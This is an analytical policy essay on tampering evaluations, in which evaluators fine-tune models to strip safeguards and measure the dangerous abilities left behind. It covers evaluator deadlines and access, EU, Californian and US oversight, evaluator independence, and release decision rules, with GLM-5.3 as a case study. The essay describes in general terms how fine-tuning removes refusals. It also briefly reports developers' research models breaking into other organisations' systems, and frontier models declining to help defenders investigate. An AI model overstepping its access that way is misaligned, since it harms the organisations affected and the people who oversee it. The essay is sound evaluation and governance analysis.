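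Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before release and a second one two days after the first. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. A short deadline probably hurts tampering tests more than prompt tests, since the first attempt at fine-tuning an unfamiliar model often fails.

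Better access, for example to log-probabilities, can make up for some of the lost time. But an evaluator with three days and full access to the activations will probably spend most of that time learning to use the tools.

### The model keeps changing

Starting on an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the tested version no longer represents the released one. If evaluators wait for the final weights, the developer has to hold back a finished model for a month while competitors release theirs.

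Evaluators can start setting up the training software, writing questions and finding good attack settings with an early checkpoint, or even the previous model. Scores from those models can't stand in for the final model's, so an evaluator with 20 days might keep the last five for testing the final weights. SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, so it could at least compare them.

If the scores move a lot between checkpoints, five days won't be enough to find out why, and the developer should delay the release or treat the worse score as the true one. Even a good result goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

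### Letting the developer run the test

Given these costs, the developer is often the only party that can run the expensive version of the test. It already has the processors, the training software and engineers who know the model. It can start during training, without waiting for access, and the weights never leave its machines. Using 200 processors around the clock for four weeks takes 134,400 processor-hours, or about $400,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, which is a large sum for a non-profit but not for a frontier developer. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for such work, and companies supply the access and the tokens. Developers therefore already cover much of the computing cost of outside tests.

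The main loss is the outsider's own effort to break the model. A supervisor can confirm from the logs that the developer ran 40 trials, but can't easily tell whether the engineers tried hard to make the attacks succeed. The developer wants to release the model, and a half-hearted attack helps it do so without anyone falsifying results. Brundage and colleagues compare developers who check their own claims to students "grading their own homework".

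Supervision can recover some of what is lost if the supervisor controls the parts of the test where weak effort would show. The supervisor could choose the attacks and the control model, write questions that the developer never sees, and order further runs when a training curve looks wrong. It could also give the developer's team a model with a known hidden ability, like the password-locked models, and see whether the team recovers it. If the team can't, its failure to draw out abilities from its own model is weak evidence that tampering couldn't do so. The supervisor should also be able to question the altered model directly, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

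The terms of the review matter as much as the technical powers. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". In a developer-run tampering test, nearly all the evidence would be non-public.

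## Who can require the test, and who can trust the result

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws that apply most directly to the largest models, and neither requires a tampering evaluation by name. A voluntary European code comes closest to requiring one. In the United States, the federal government tests a model only if the developer agrees, and the developer usually has a say in what outsiders publish about the model.

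The table shows who held which powers in early December 2026.

| Law or arrangement | Who can demand a test | Who can demand access to internals | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release | Fine-tuning or other tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can also run its own | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Requires adversarial testing, but does not list fine-tuning as a form of it |
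| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but signatories promise internal and outside tests | Nobody, but signatories promise "appropriate" access | The Commission, and sometimes the public in summary | The developer, which promises to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable | Named as a test method and as an attack to resist |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | The public, in summary | Nobody | Not named as a test |
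| US testing framework of August 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Federal agencies | Nobody | The text is unpublished |
| Developers' agreements with CAISI, the US testing centre | Nobody | Nobody | CAISI and the developer | Nobody | Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed |
| White House Accord | Nobody, but signatories promise an outside audit | Nobody | The auditor and a committee of the board | Nobody | Not among its four layers of controls |
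| Testing by AISI, the UK institute | Nobody | Nobody | AISI and the developer | Nobody | Depends on what each developer allows |

### The European Union

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work, even if the model's weights are published. But the article does not define adversarial testing, so a developer could argue that attacking the model with prompts is enough.

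That argument is much harder to make for a company that has signed the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. The Code lists fine-tuning as a technique for bringing out a model's abilities, and signatories have to match the effort that a realistic attacker could make. Their safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, taking into account how they plan to release the model. Although the Code never uses the term "tampering evaluation", a signatory that publishes a model's weights probably can't meet these commitments without one.

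Under the Code, evaluators should get, where appropriate, activations, gradients, raw outputs, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. What counts as appropriate depends on the risk and the test method. The developer makes that judgement first, and an evaluator who disagrees has no right of appeal. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels to fill this gap.

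Signatories also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a lot for tampering tests, because few organisations outside the developers can fine-tune a very large model. Meta, which published the Llama models, declined to sign the Code in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

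The Commission has stronger powers than any other body in the table. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording is broad enough to cover fine-tuning and activations, though it mentions neither. Under Article 93, it can have the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

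These powers work better for closed models than for open ones. The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's permission before release, so the Commission may well start investigating a model only after it is out. A company that runs its own service can shut the model off the same day. If the company has published the weights, a recall order can get the official download page taken down, but it can't remove the copies people have already made. For an open-weight model, the Commission would have to act in the weeks before release, when it has the least information.

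The public may never see what the Commission finds. Its officials must protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain, and Article 92 does not require them to publish an evaluation.

### California

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, but gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

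The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must cover their use of outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outsiders were involved.

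SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning towards a model's total, but does not list fine-tuning as something to test. Its only other mention of tampering is a requirement that developers report unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This requirement fits stolen weights better than openly released ones, because developers that publish weights generally let people modify them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to explain how their testing dealt with modifications made after training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

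SB 53 can still make a tampering evaluation binding on a developer that has promised one. Suppose the developer of Tarn, the invented model from the sample test plan, writes in its framework that it will fine-tune every open-weight model on biology before release. If it then skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A rival couldn't be penalized for breaking a promise it never made, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising as little as possible.

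The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to keep a risky model off the market. Singer and colleagues say the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. They see the disclosures mainly as evidence for better laws later. That aim is sensible because so few developers have reported a tampering test.

### The unpublished federal framework

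President Trump ordered a federal testing framework on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, and officials finished it by the August 1 deadline. The framework is voluntary and covers hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside government checks either step.

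The White House briefed some companies on the framework but did not publish it. On the day of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they planned to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found that it was still unreleased, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes fine-tuning.

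Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that the government was already running, some of which use altered models. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. So federal testers can probably measure what some models do without refusals, but it is unknown whether they can train a model themselves.

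Tampering with gpt-oss helped much more in biology than in hacking. If other models behave the same way, a framework that covers only hacking leaves out the field where a tampering evaluation is most likely to change the conclusion.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the briefings also largely left out open-source developers, for whom the question is especially pressing, and that a coalition from left and right wants the document published. A company that plans to release weights cannot prepare for a test it has not seen. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the criteria, the companies covered and the trusted partners are all secret, so the public would have to take the word of the White House and the developers.

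### The Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports. The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

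The companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the January date they will also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

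A company can pass an audit of its controls without anyone having tested its model for tampering. Suppose its control for biological risk is to run a set of 500 prompts on every new model. The auditor could confirm that staff ran all 500, recorded the answers properly and told the board, and give the control a clean report, even though nobody had tried changing the model's weights. The auditor would catch the omission only if the company's standards included tampering, or if the auditor was free to say that the standards were too weak. Much of what an audit catches will therefore depend on the January standards, which the companies are writing.

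OpenAI said that the agreements it signed with four outside assessors on November 16 fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The quoted terms of those agreements do not mention fine-tuning. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the Accord without letting anyone run a tampering evaluation.

The Accord also covers only its signatories. Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, which have all published large open-weight models, are not among them.

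### Stopping a release in the United States

Federal officials have influenced releases without having formal power to block them. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also says that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals for releases. A company that depends on good relations with the government may find such a request hard to refuse. The company cannot appeal the request, and the public does not learn what evidence it was based on.

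A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would replace some of this with a legal test. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

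A tampering result would be a poor fit for the "imminent" standard. If six weeks of fine-tuning turn Tarn into a competent guide to making a pathogen, the government has shown that somebody could do the same after release. A judge might reasonably ask who is about to do it. If the weights are open, the model may have been on thousands of computers for months by the time officials can name that person.

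A high bar has some merit, because a court would make officials present their evidence and let the developer answer it, which nobody did in July. The problem is the word "imminent" more than the court. A judge could still make the decision, but a better standard for open-weight models would be whether publication would make severe harm substantially more likely and could not be undone.

### Governments competing to test first

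Developers can also lose control over who tests a model. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK's AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico's sources, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a senior official defended it by saying "they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners.

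The administration has since dropped the request, according to the Telegraph report of October 11 that The Straits Times relayed.

The request was understandable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government would want access first. But about 12 business days passed between the first report of the request and the report of its reversal, more than half of the 20 business days that the Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. An institute that can lose access for that long because of a decision made in another country cannot guarantee that it will be able to run a tampering test.

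Government testers publish unevenly too. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. When OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had found in 2025, NIST, which houses CAISI, referred readers to the companies' own blog posts. But US government testers published detailed findings on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In these cases, at least, the public got a government account of only the Chinese models.

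### How a developer can shape an honest result

A published result can mislead even when nobody lies. Suppose a developer hires three honest, competent evaluators to tamper with the lock model, and each has an independent 70% chance of finding an attack that works. The chance that all three find one is 0.7³, or about 34%, so there is about a 66% chance that at least one finds nothing. If the developer may choose which report to publish, it can then publish only a report of no working attack, and readers will have no way to know about the other two.

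Choosing the evaluator in advance can have a similar effect. A developer that prefers organisations known for prompt testing will get the results of prompt tests. It can also set terms that rule out a test it would rather avoid, for instance by offering a helpful-only model but no fine-tuning access. It can keep a veto over publication, as OpenAI did with METR's reviews of gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

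The most persistent pressure on evaluators may be the hope of being invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose both a job offer and his next evaluation if his report is anything short of glowing. Without falsifying a score, such an evaluator can stop after ten attack settings when he might have tried forty, and in a tampering evaluation that may be enough to change the result.

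After an open-weight model is released, anyone can repeat the test. Because the code and weights were public, Qi and colleagues could show that the published claims for TAR and RepNoise did not hold. A developer that exaggerates how well its open model resists tampering risks embarrassment within weeks. The correction comes too late to affect the release, but the prospect of it should encourage some honesty beforehand. Outsiders cannot check closed models this way. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing incidents in which developers' research models broke into other organisations' systems, but complains that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

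### Proposals for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The standard checks evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing. Bak-Coleman sees loopholes in the standard. He says the employment check misses people who recently left a developer, consulted for one or have a job offer pending. He also says that disclosure does not stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and that donors to evaluation groups can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

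Some of these gaps would be easy to close, for example by adding pending job offers to the check. A long ban on former employees would exclude many qualified evaluators, because most engineers who have trained very large models learned to do it at the large developers. Tampering evaluations need these engineers more than other tests do. Policy work draws on a similarly small pool of people. The Carnegie report on SB 53 discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that handles AI incident reports. A waiting period of a few months with full disclosure is probably the strictest rule that is practical for now.

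AEF-1 cannot do much about developers' control over future access, as Bak-Coleman also argues. Evaluators can bind themselves to rules, but the developer still decides whom to invite. Only a law, or a contract that covers several releases and cannot be cancelled because of a bad report, would stop the developer from using that decision as leverage.

AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, after the heads of several developers had promised to embed outsiders in their companies. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. They should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or take any payment that depends on their findings. The Forum also asks for several evaluators at each company and for openness about where they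 disagree. That last condition directly addresses the three-report problem, provided that the developer has to name every evaluator it hired. The ban on other business would raise a question about whether Goodfire qualifies, since Mowshowitz compared its work for OpenAI to contract work.

In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company and to work under standard terms that stop it from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A tampering evaluation that the developer runs and an outsider reviews on paper would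 belong near the bottom of such a scale. It would still have some value, but readers would know that it is weaker evidence than an independent attack on the model.

For the federal framework, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would separate the people who set the standard from those who apply it. It would offer less protection against political pressure, since the government would be paying the assessors.

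### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) examined how to make the results of outside evaluations useful, at a time when developers were promising outsiders more access than ever. Tampering evaluations show why access does not by itself provide evidence.

Suppose two evaluators get the same access to Tarn and four weeks to fine-tune it. The first reports that it had deep access and found no serious cause for concern. The second reports that it tested the April checkpoint, that the developer refused one of the evaluator's five datasets, that its attacks worked on an older control model, and that the best of 60 runs raised Tarn's biology score from 12 to 41. Readers have to take the first evaluator's conclusion on trust, but they can see how hard the second evaluator tried and what it was unable to try, and can use that to disagree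 with its conclusion.

The second kind of report puts little burden on the developer if both sides agree on its contents beforehand. They could give the test plan to a third party before the first run, as in the sample plan for Tarn, and commit to publishing a result for every attack in the plan. Readers could then see if a result was missing, even if the developer had a veto over the details.

### What developers can fairly object to

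Developers have good reasons not to let outsiders publish everything. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* reports that commenters told the US government in 2023 that access could expose trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. Publishing the results of tampering carries a more specific danger, because a report that gives the training data and settings behind the most harmful version of a model saves an attacker much of the work.

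Some secrecy about government thresholds is also reasonable, because a developer that knows exactly which hacking score triggers a federal review could tune a model to score just below it. That risk justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the cut-off, but it is a poor reason to hide which fields the framework covers, whether testers fine-tune the models, or who qualifies as a trusted partner.

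Small developers can object to the cost of mandatory testing. A company with a billion dollars in revenue could afford a test on the scale of OpenAI's for gpt-oss, but requiring one might stop a university from releasing open models. A lawmaker could require developers to test every model above a certain ability with its refusals removed, which is cheap, and require the expensive step of training the model in dangerous fields only for the few models that come close to a danger threshold.

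Developers also say they need to read a report before it is published, to correct mistakes and remove hazardous details. That is fair, but it doesn't require giving them the right to approve the report. Under SB 53, a company may remove passages from its own disclosures to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule could work for an outside evaluator's report. The developer could then remove instructions for breaking the model's safeguards, but would have to leave in the finding that the evaluator broke them.

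## From a test result to a release decision

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. Safeguards failed on all 21 models on TamperBench, so a developer learns very little about whether to release a model from seeing its safeguards fail too. Some models have few refusals to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, but if both were open-weight models, someone could remove that difference in about an afternoon.

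A developer learns more by asking what the tampered model can do, for whom, and with what resources. To get the lock model's score of 40 without refusals, an attacker needs only a short fine-tune, or no training at all once somebody shares the stripped copy. Reaching 70 also takes a locksmithing course that few burglars have, so the developer needs to see each score alongside what an attacker would need to reach it. The same broken safeguard is also more serious in a larger model, given the evidence Tse and colleagues cite that larger models gain more dangerous ability when they lose their safeguards.

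### From score to harm

Suppose a tampered model scores 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. To make a release decision, the developer has to judge, with less evidence at each step, what a real person could do with the model, how much harm would probably follow, and whether that much harm is acceptable.

A model's score on a hacking test can be a poor guide to its real ability. ExploitBench sets 41 tasks in attacking software and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists Kimi K3 at 32.2%. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it did not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. Different teams ran the two evaluations, so the figures may not be exactly comparable, but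 a model can evidently score about a third on the benchmark without ever running arbitrary code.

In biology, most of the missing evidence concerns how much a tampered model helps people. The most direct test would give some novices the tampered model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists laboratory studies among the "deep dives" the company may use to check its automated tests. Such a study would probably take much longer than the few weeks evaluators usually get, and someone would have to supervise novices using a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

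Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability isn't enough to estimate the likely harm, which also depends on how many people try to cause it. Suppose the tampered lock model raises a burglar's chance of getting through a particular kind of door from 1% to 5%. If 200 people try each year, break-ins rise from two a year to ten. If 20 people try, they rise from one every five years to one a year. The evaluation can at best provide the two percentages, not the number of attempts. For biological attacks, there are fortunately very few past cases from which to estimate that number.

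Society's defences also affect the release decision. Tse and colleagues weigh the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which it runs against society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if DNA suppliers had started checking their orders in the meantime. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement and offer no formula for combining these factors, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same score.

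The last step is a value judgement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fine-tuning tests cannot determine how small the chance of such harm must be, or what benefits would justify the risk. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

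### The case for each decision rule

A developer could refuse to publish any model whose score after tampering passes a fixed threshold, regardless of what others have released. This rule is attractive because the developer can write it down before the test and outsiders can check it afterwards. It also doesn't loosen when a competitor becomes reckless. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology works roughly like this. It is based on how much the model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so new open models don't change it.

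A fixed threshold works poorly once a better model is already on the internet. Withholding a second model then prevents little harm, but it still keeps researchers and companies from using it.

A marginal-risk rule addresses this by counting only the risk that the release adds. If an attacker can already download a model that scores 55, the developer of a model that scores 58 is responsible only for the difference. The case for this rule is stronger if restricting models also causes harm, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues. Gomes expects that people who are denied open models, and offered no supervised alternative, will turn to informal channels and offshore providers that nobody audits. The evidence comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors past export controls, and 69% of organisations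 in a 2025 survey knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, so for much of the world, downloaded weights are one of the few ways to run a capable model without depending on a foreign provider.

Defenders also lose a useful tool when a model's weights stay closed. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026) that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American frontier models declined to help.

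These arguments are strong for a model that trails the best open ones but much weaker for one that is well ahead of them. Smuggled chips and banned chatbots show that people get around restrictions when a substitute exists, but there is no substitute if nobody has published anything as capable. Gomes doesn't argue for unconditional release either, and wants checks built into the chips that run the models.

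The main objection to a marginal rule is that small increases add up, as they did in the summer of 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on June 16. Kimi K3 followed in July and GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Z.AI reports ExploitBench scores of 24.4%, 32.2% and 54.4% for the three models. Comparing each model only with the one before would have shown gains of 8 and 22 points, while the best open score rose by 30 points over about ten weeks.

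Tse and colleagues favour a lower threshold for open weights than for closed models, because an open release exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once, in settings the developer can't see, and can't be undone. A capability that would be tolerable behind a monitored service can therefore be unacceptable in a downloadable model. Critics can fairly reply that this rule may block a model that adds almost nothing to what is already public. Applying the rule also requires a figure for how much lower the threshold should be, which Tse and colleagues don't give.

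### A worked decision

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has decided that a score of 60 on its biology test marks a dangerous model. After tampering, its new model scores 58, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 62. The best open model already available scores 55 after the same tampering.

The score of 58 is below the fixed threshold of 60, so the developer publishes. But the interval runs up to 62. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 16% chance that its true score is above 60. A stricter rule that requires the whole interval to be below the threshold would stop the release. The developer has to choose between these rules before seeing the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that lets it publish.

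Suppose the marginal rule allows a gain of up to five points, and the developer publishes the new model because it gains three. The true gain may still exceed the limit, because the older model's score is uncertain as well as the new one's. If both scores could be off by four points, the difference could be off by nearly six, and the new model might be anywhere from three points behind the older one to nine points ahead.

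A short calculation shows why an irreversible release needs a lower threshold. Let publishing a safe model be worth 1 unit of benefit and publishing a dangerous one cost 20. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 20

which means p has to be below 1/21, or about 5%. Now suppose the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service. It can spot misuse and withdraw the model, and this prevents nine-tenths of the harm, so the cost of a mistake falls to 2. The service is worthwhile as long as p is below one in three. At 16%, the developer should offer the model as a service and keep the weights.

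These limits can also be converted to scores. Given this test's margin of error, a measured score of about 57 means a 5% chance of danger, and a score of about 59 means a one-in-three chance. The open-weight threshold is therefore 57. If the developer halved the margin of error, which could be done with more questions and repeats, the threshold would rise to just over 58 and the same model could be released with open weights.

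Suppose three more models follow, each three points better than the last. Suppose also, as in the table, that somebody publishes every one, so each becomes the comparison for the next.

| Model | Tampered score | Gain on best open model | Fixed threshold of 60 | Marginal gain of up to 5 | Open-weight threshold of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 58 | 3 | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
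| The second | 61 | 3 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| The third | 64 | 3 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| The fourth | 67 | 3 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |

The marginal rule allows the release of a model that scores 67, seven points above the level the developer called dangerous. Each gain was smaller than the margin of error on a single score. If four companies had each released one model, each could truthfully say it had added only three points.

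Keeping the baseline fixed would fix much of this. Measured against the original 55, the gains are 3, 6, 9 and 12, so an allowance of five points would stop the series at the second model. Tse and colleagues recommend a looser approach, periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The sample plan for Tarn combined a marginal rule with an absolute limit, which also works. These remedies don't help much if other developers ignore them. If a company holds back a model that scores 67 while a rival's model that scores 64 is already on thousands of computers, it prevents only the harm from the extra three points and probably loses customers.

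### When the developer keeps the weights

After releasing a closed model, a developer can still improve its filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. AISI says these options are lost permanently once the weights are public. For a closed model, a bad tampering result therefore mainly affects how much evidence the developer needs to provide that its other safeguards work.

A developer can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Safeguards Report that its framework requires for models above the High threshold. The report describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well they work, the remaining risk and any limitations of the evidence. To show that malicious users can't cause such harm, OpenAI may argue that the model resists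 jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

Developers should present a tampering result before any of these arguments, when they state what the model could do if every safeguard failed. If the tampered lock model still can't help with a modern lock, the developer hardly needs to discuss filters. The developer should leave a margin in that claim, because fine-tuning gives only a loose upper limit on what prompts can elicit. OpenAI's framework treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model may do in use.

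If the tampered model is dangerous, the case for release has to rest on the filters, monitors and account checks. The tampering test doesn't measure how well those work, so the developer needs separate tests of the complete service. It also has to guard the weights more closely, since anyone who stole them could repeat the evaluator's fine-tuning. Both OpenAI and Meta tie stronger security to higher risk levels, so a tampering result can lead to tighter security for a closed model even if no customer could get the same answers through the service.

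None of OpenAI's three arguments holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can remove the refusals, nobody monitors the model on a private computer, and everyone has access to it. The developer can then argue only that the tampered model isn't capable enough to matter or that attackers already have something as good. OpenAI relied on both of these arguments for gpt-oss.

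### Options short of open release

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, according to the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of how people use them |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and from the sites that host the model | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, limits the model to particular uses, or offers a hosted service while it decides about the weights |
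| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line for its field | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates again |

Whether a model is in the green zone depends on its score after tampering, so a developer that has tested only the untouched model cannot place it there. The table gives no numbers. The red lines are in a companion framework, and Tse and colleagues leave the developer to judge whether a model crosses them.

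The invented model that scored 58 would probably be rated yellow, which gives the developer the most options. One is to let approved users download the weights, but a single careless or dishonest user could make them public. Casper and colleagues describe more technical compromises. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so nobody outside holds a complete copy. Every token must cross the network, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of reconstructing them depends on how many the developer keeps. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many users won't have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions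 of parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

All of these can serve as steps towards open weights, but the last step raises the same question again. Unless the developer changes the weights during a trial period, they are as easy to tamper with after it as before. Other people may be better prepared by then, however. A few weeks' notice helps more in cybersecurity, where partners can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it, than in biology, where a few weeks are not enough to develop a vaccine.

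### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, without releasing the weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company said it would publish them in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. A small group of launch partners got access first, and only verified users were to get the most sensitive security functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia's later framework with Z.AI uses this release as its example of the staged approach.

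Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. It said in a statement, carried in IT Home's report on *GLM-5.3*, that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service to others. That requirement would apply to a large cloud company but would be unlikely to cover someone who wants to use the model for crime.

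Z.AI had described systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights that people download, and fine-tuning removes it. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model.

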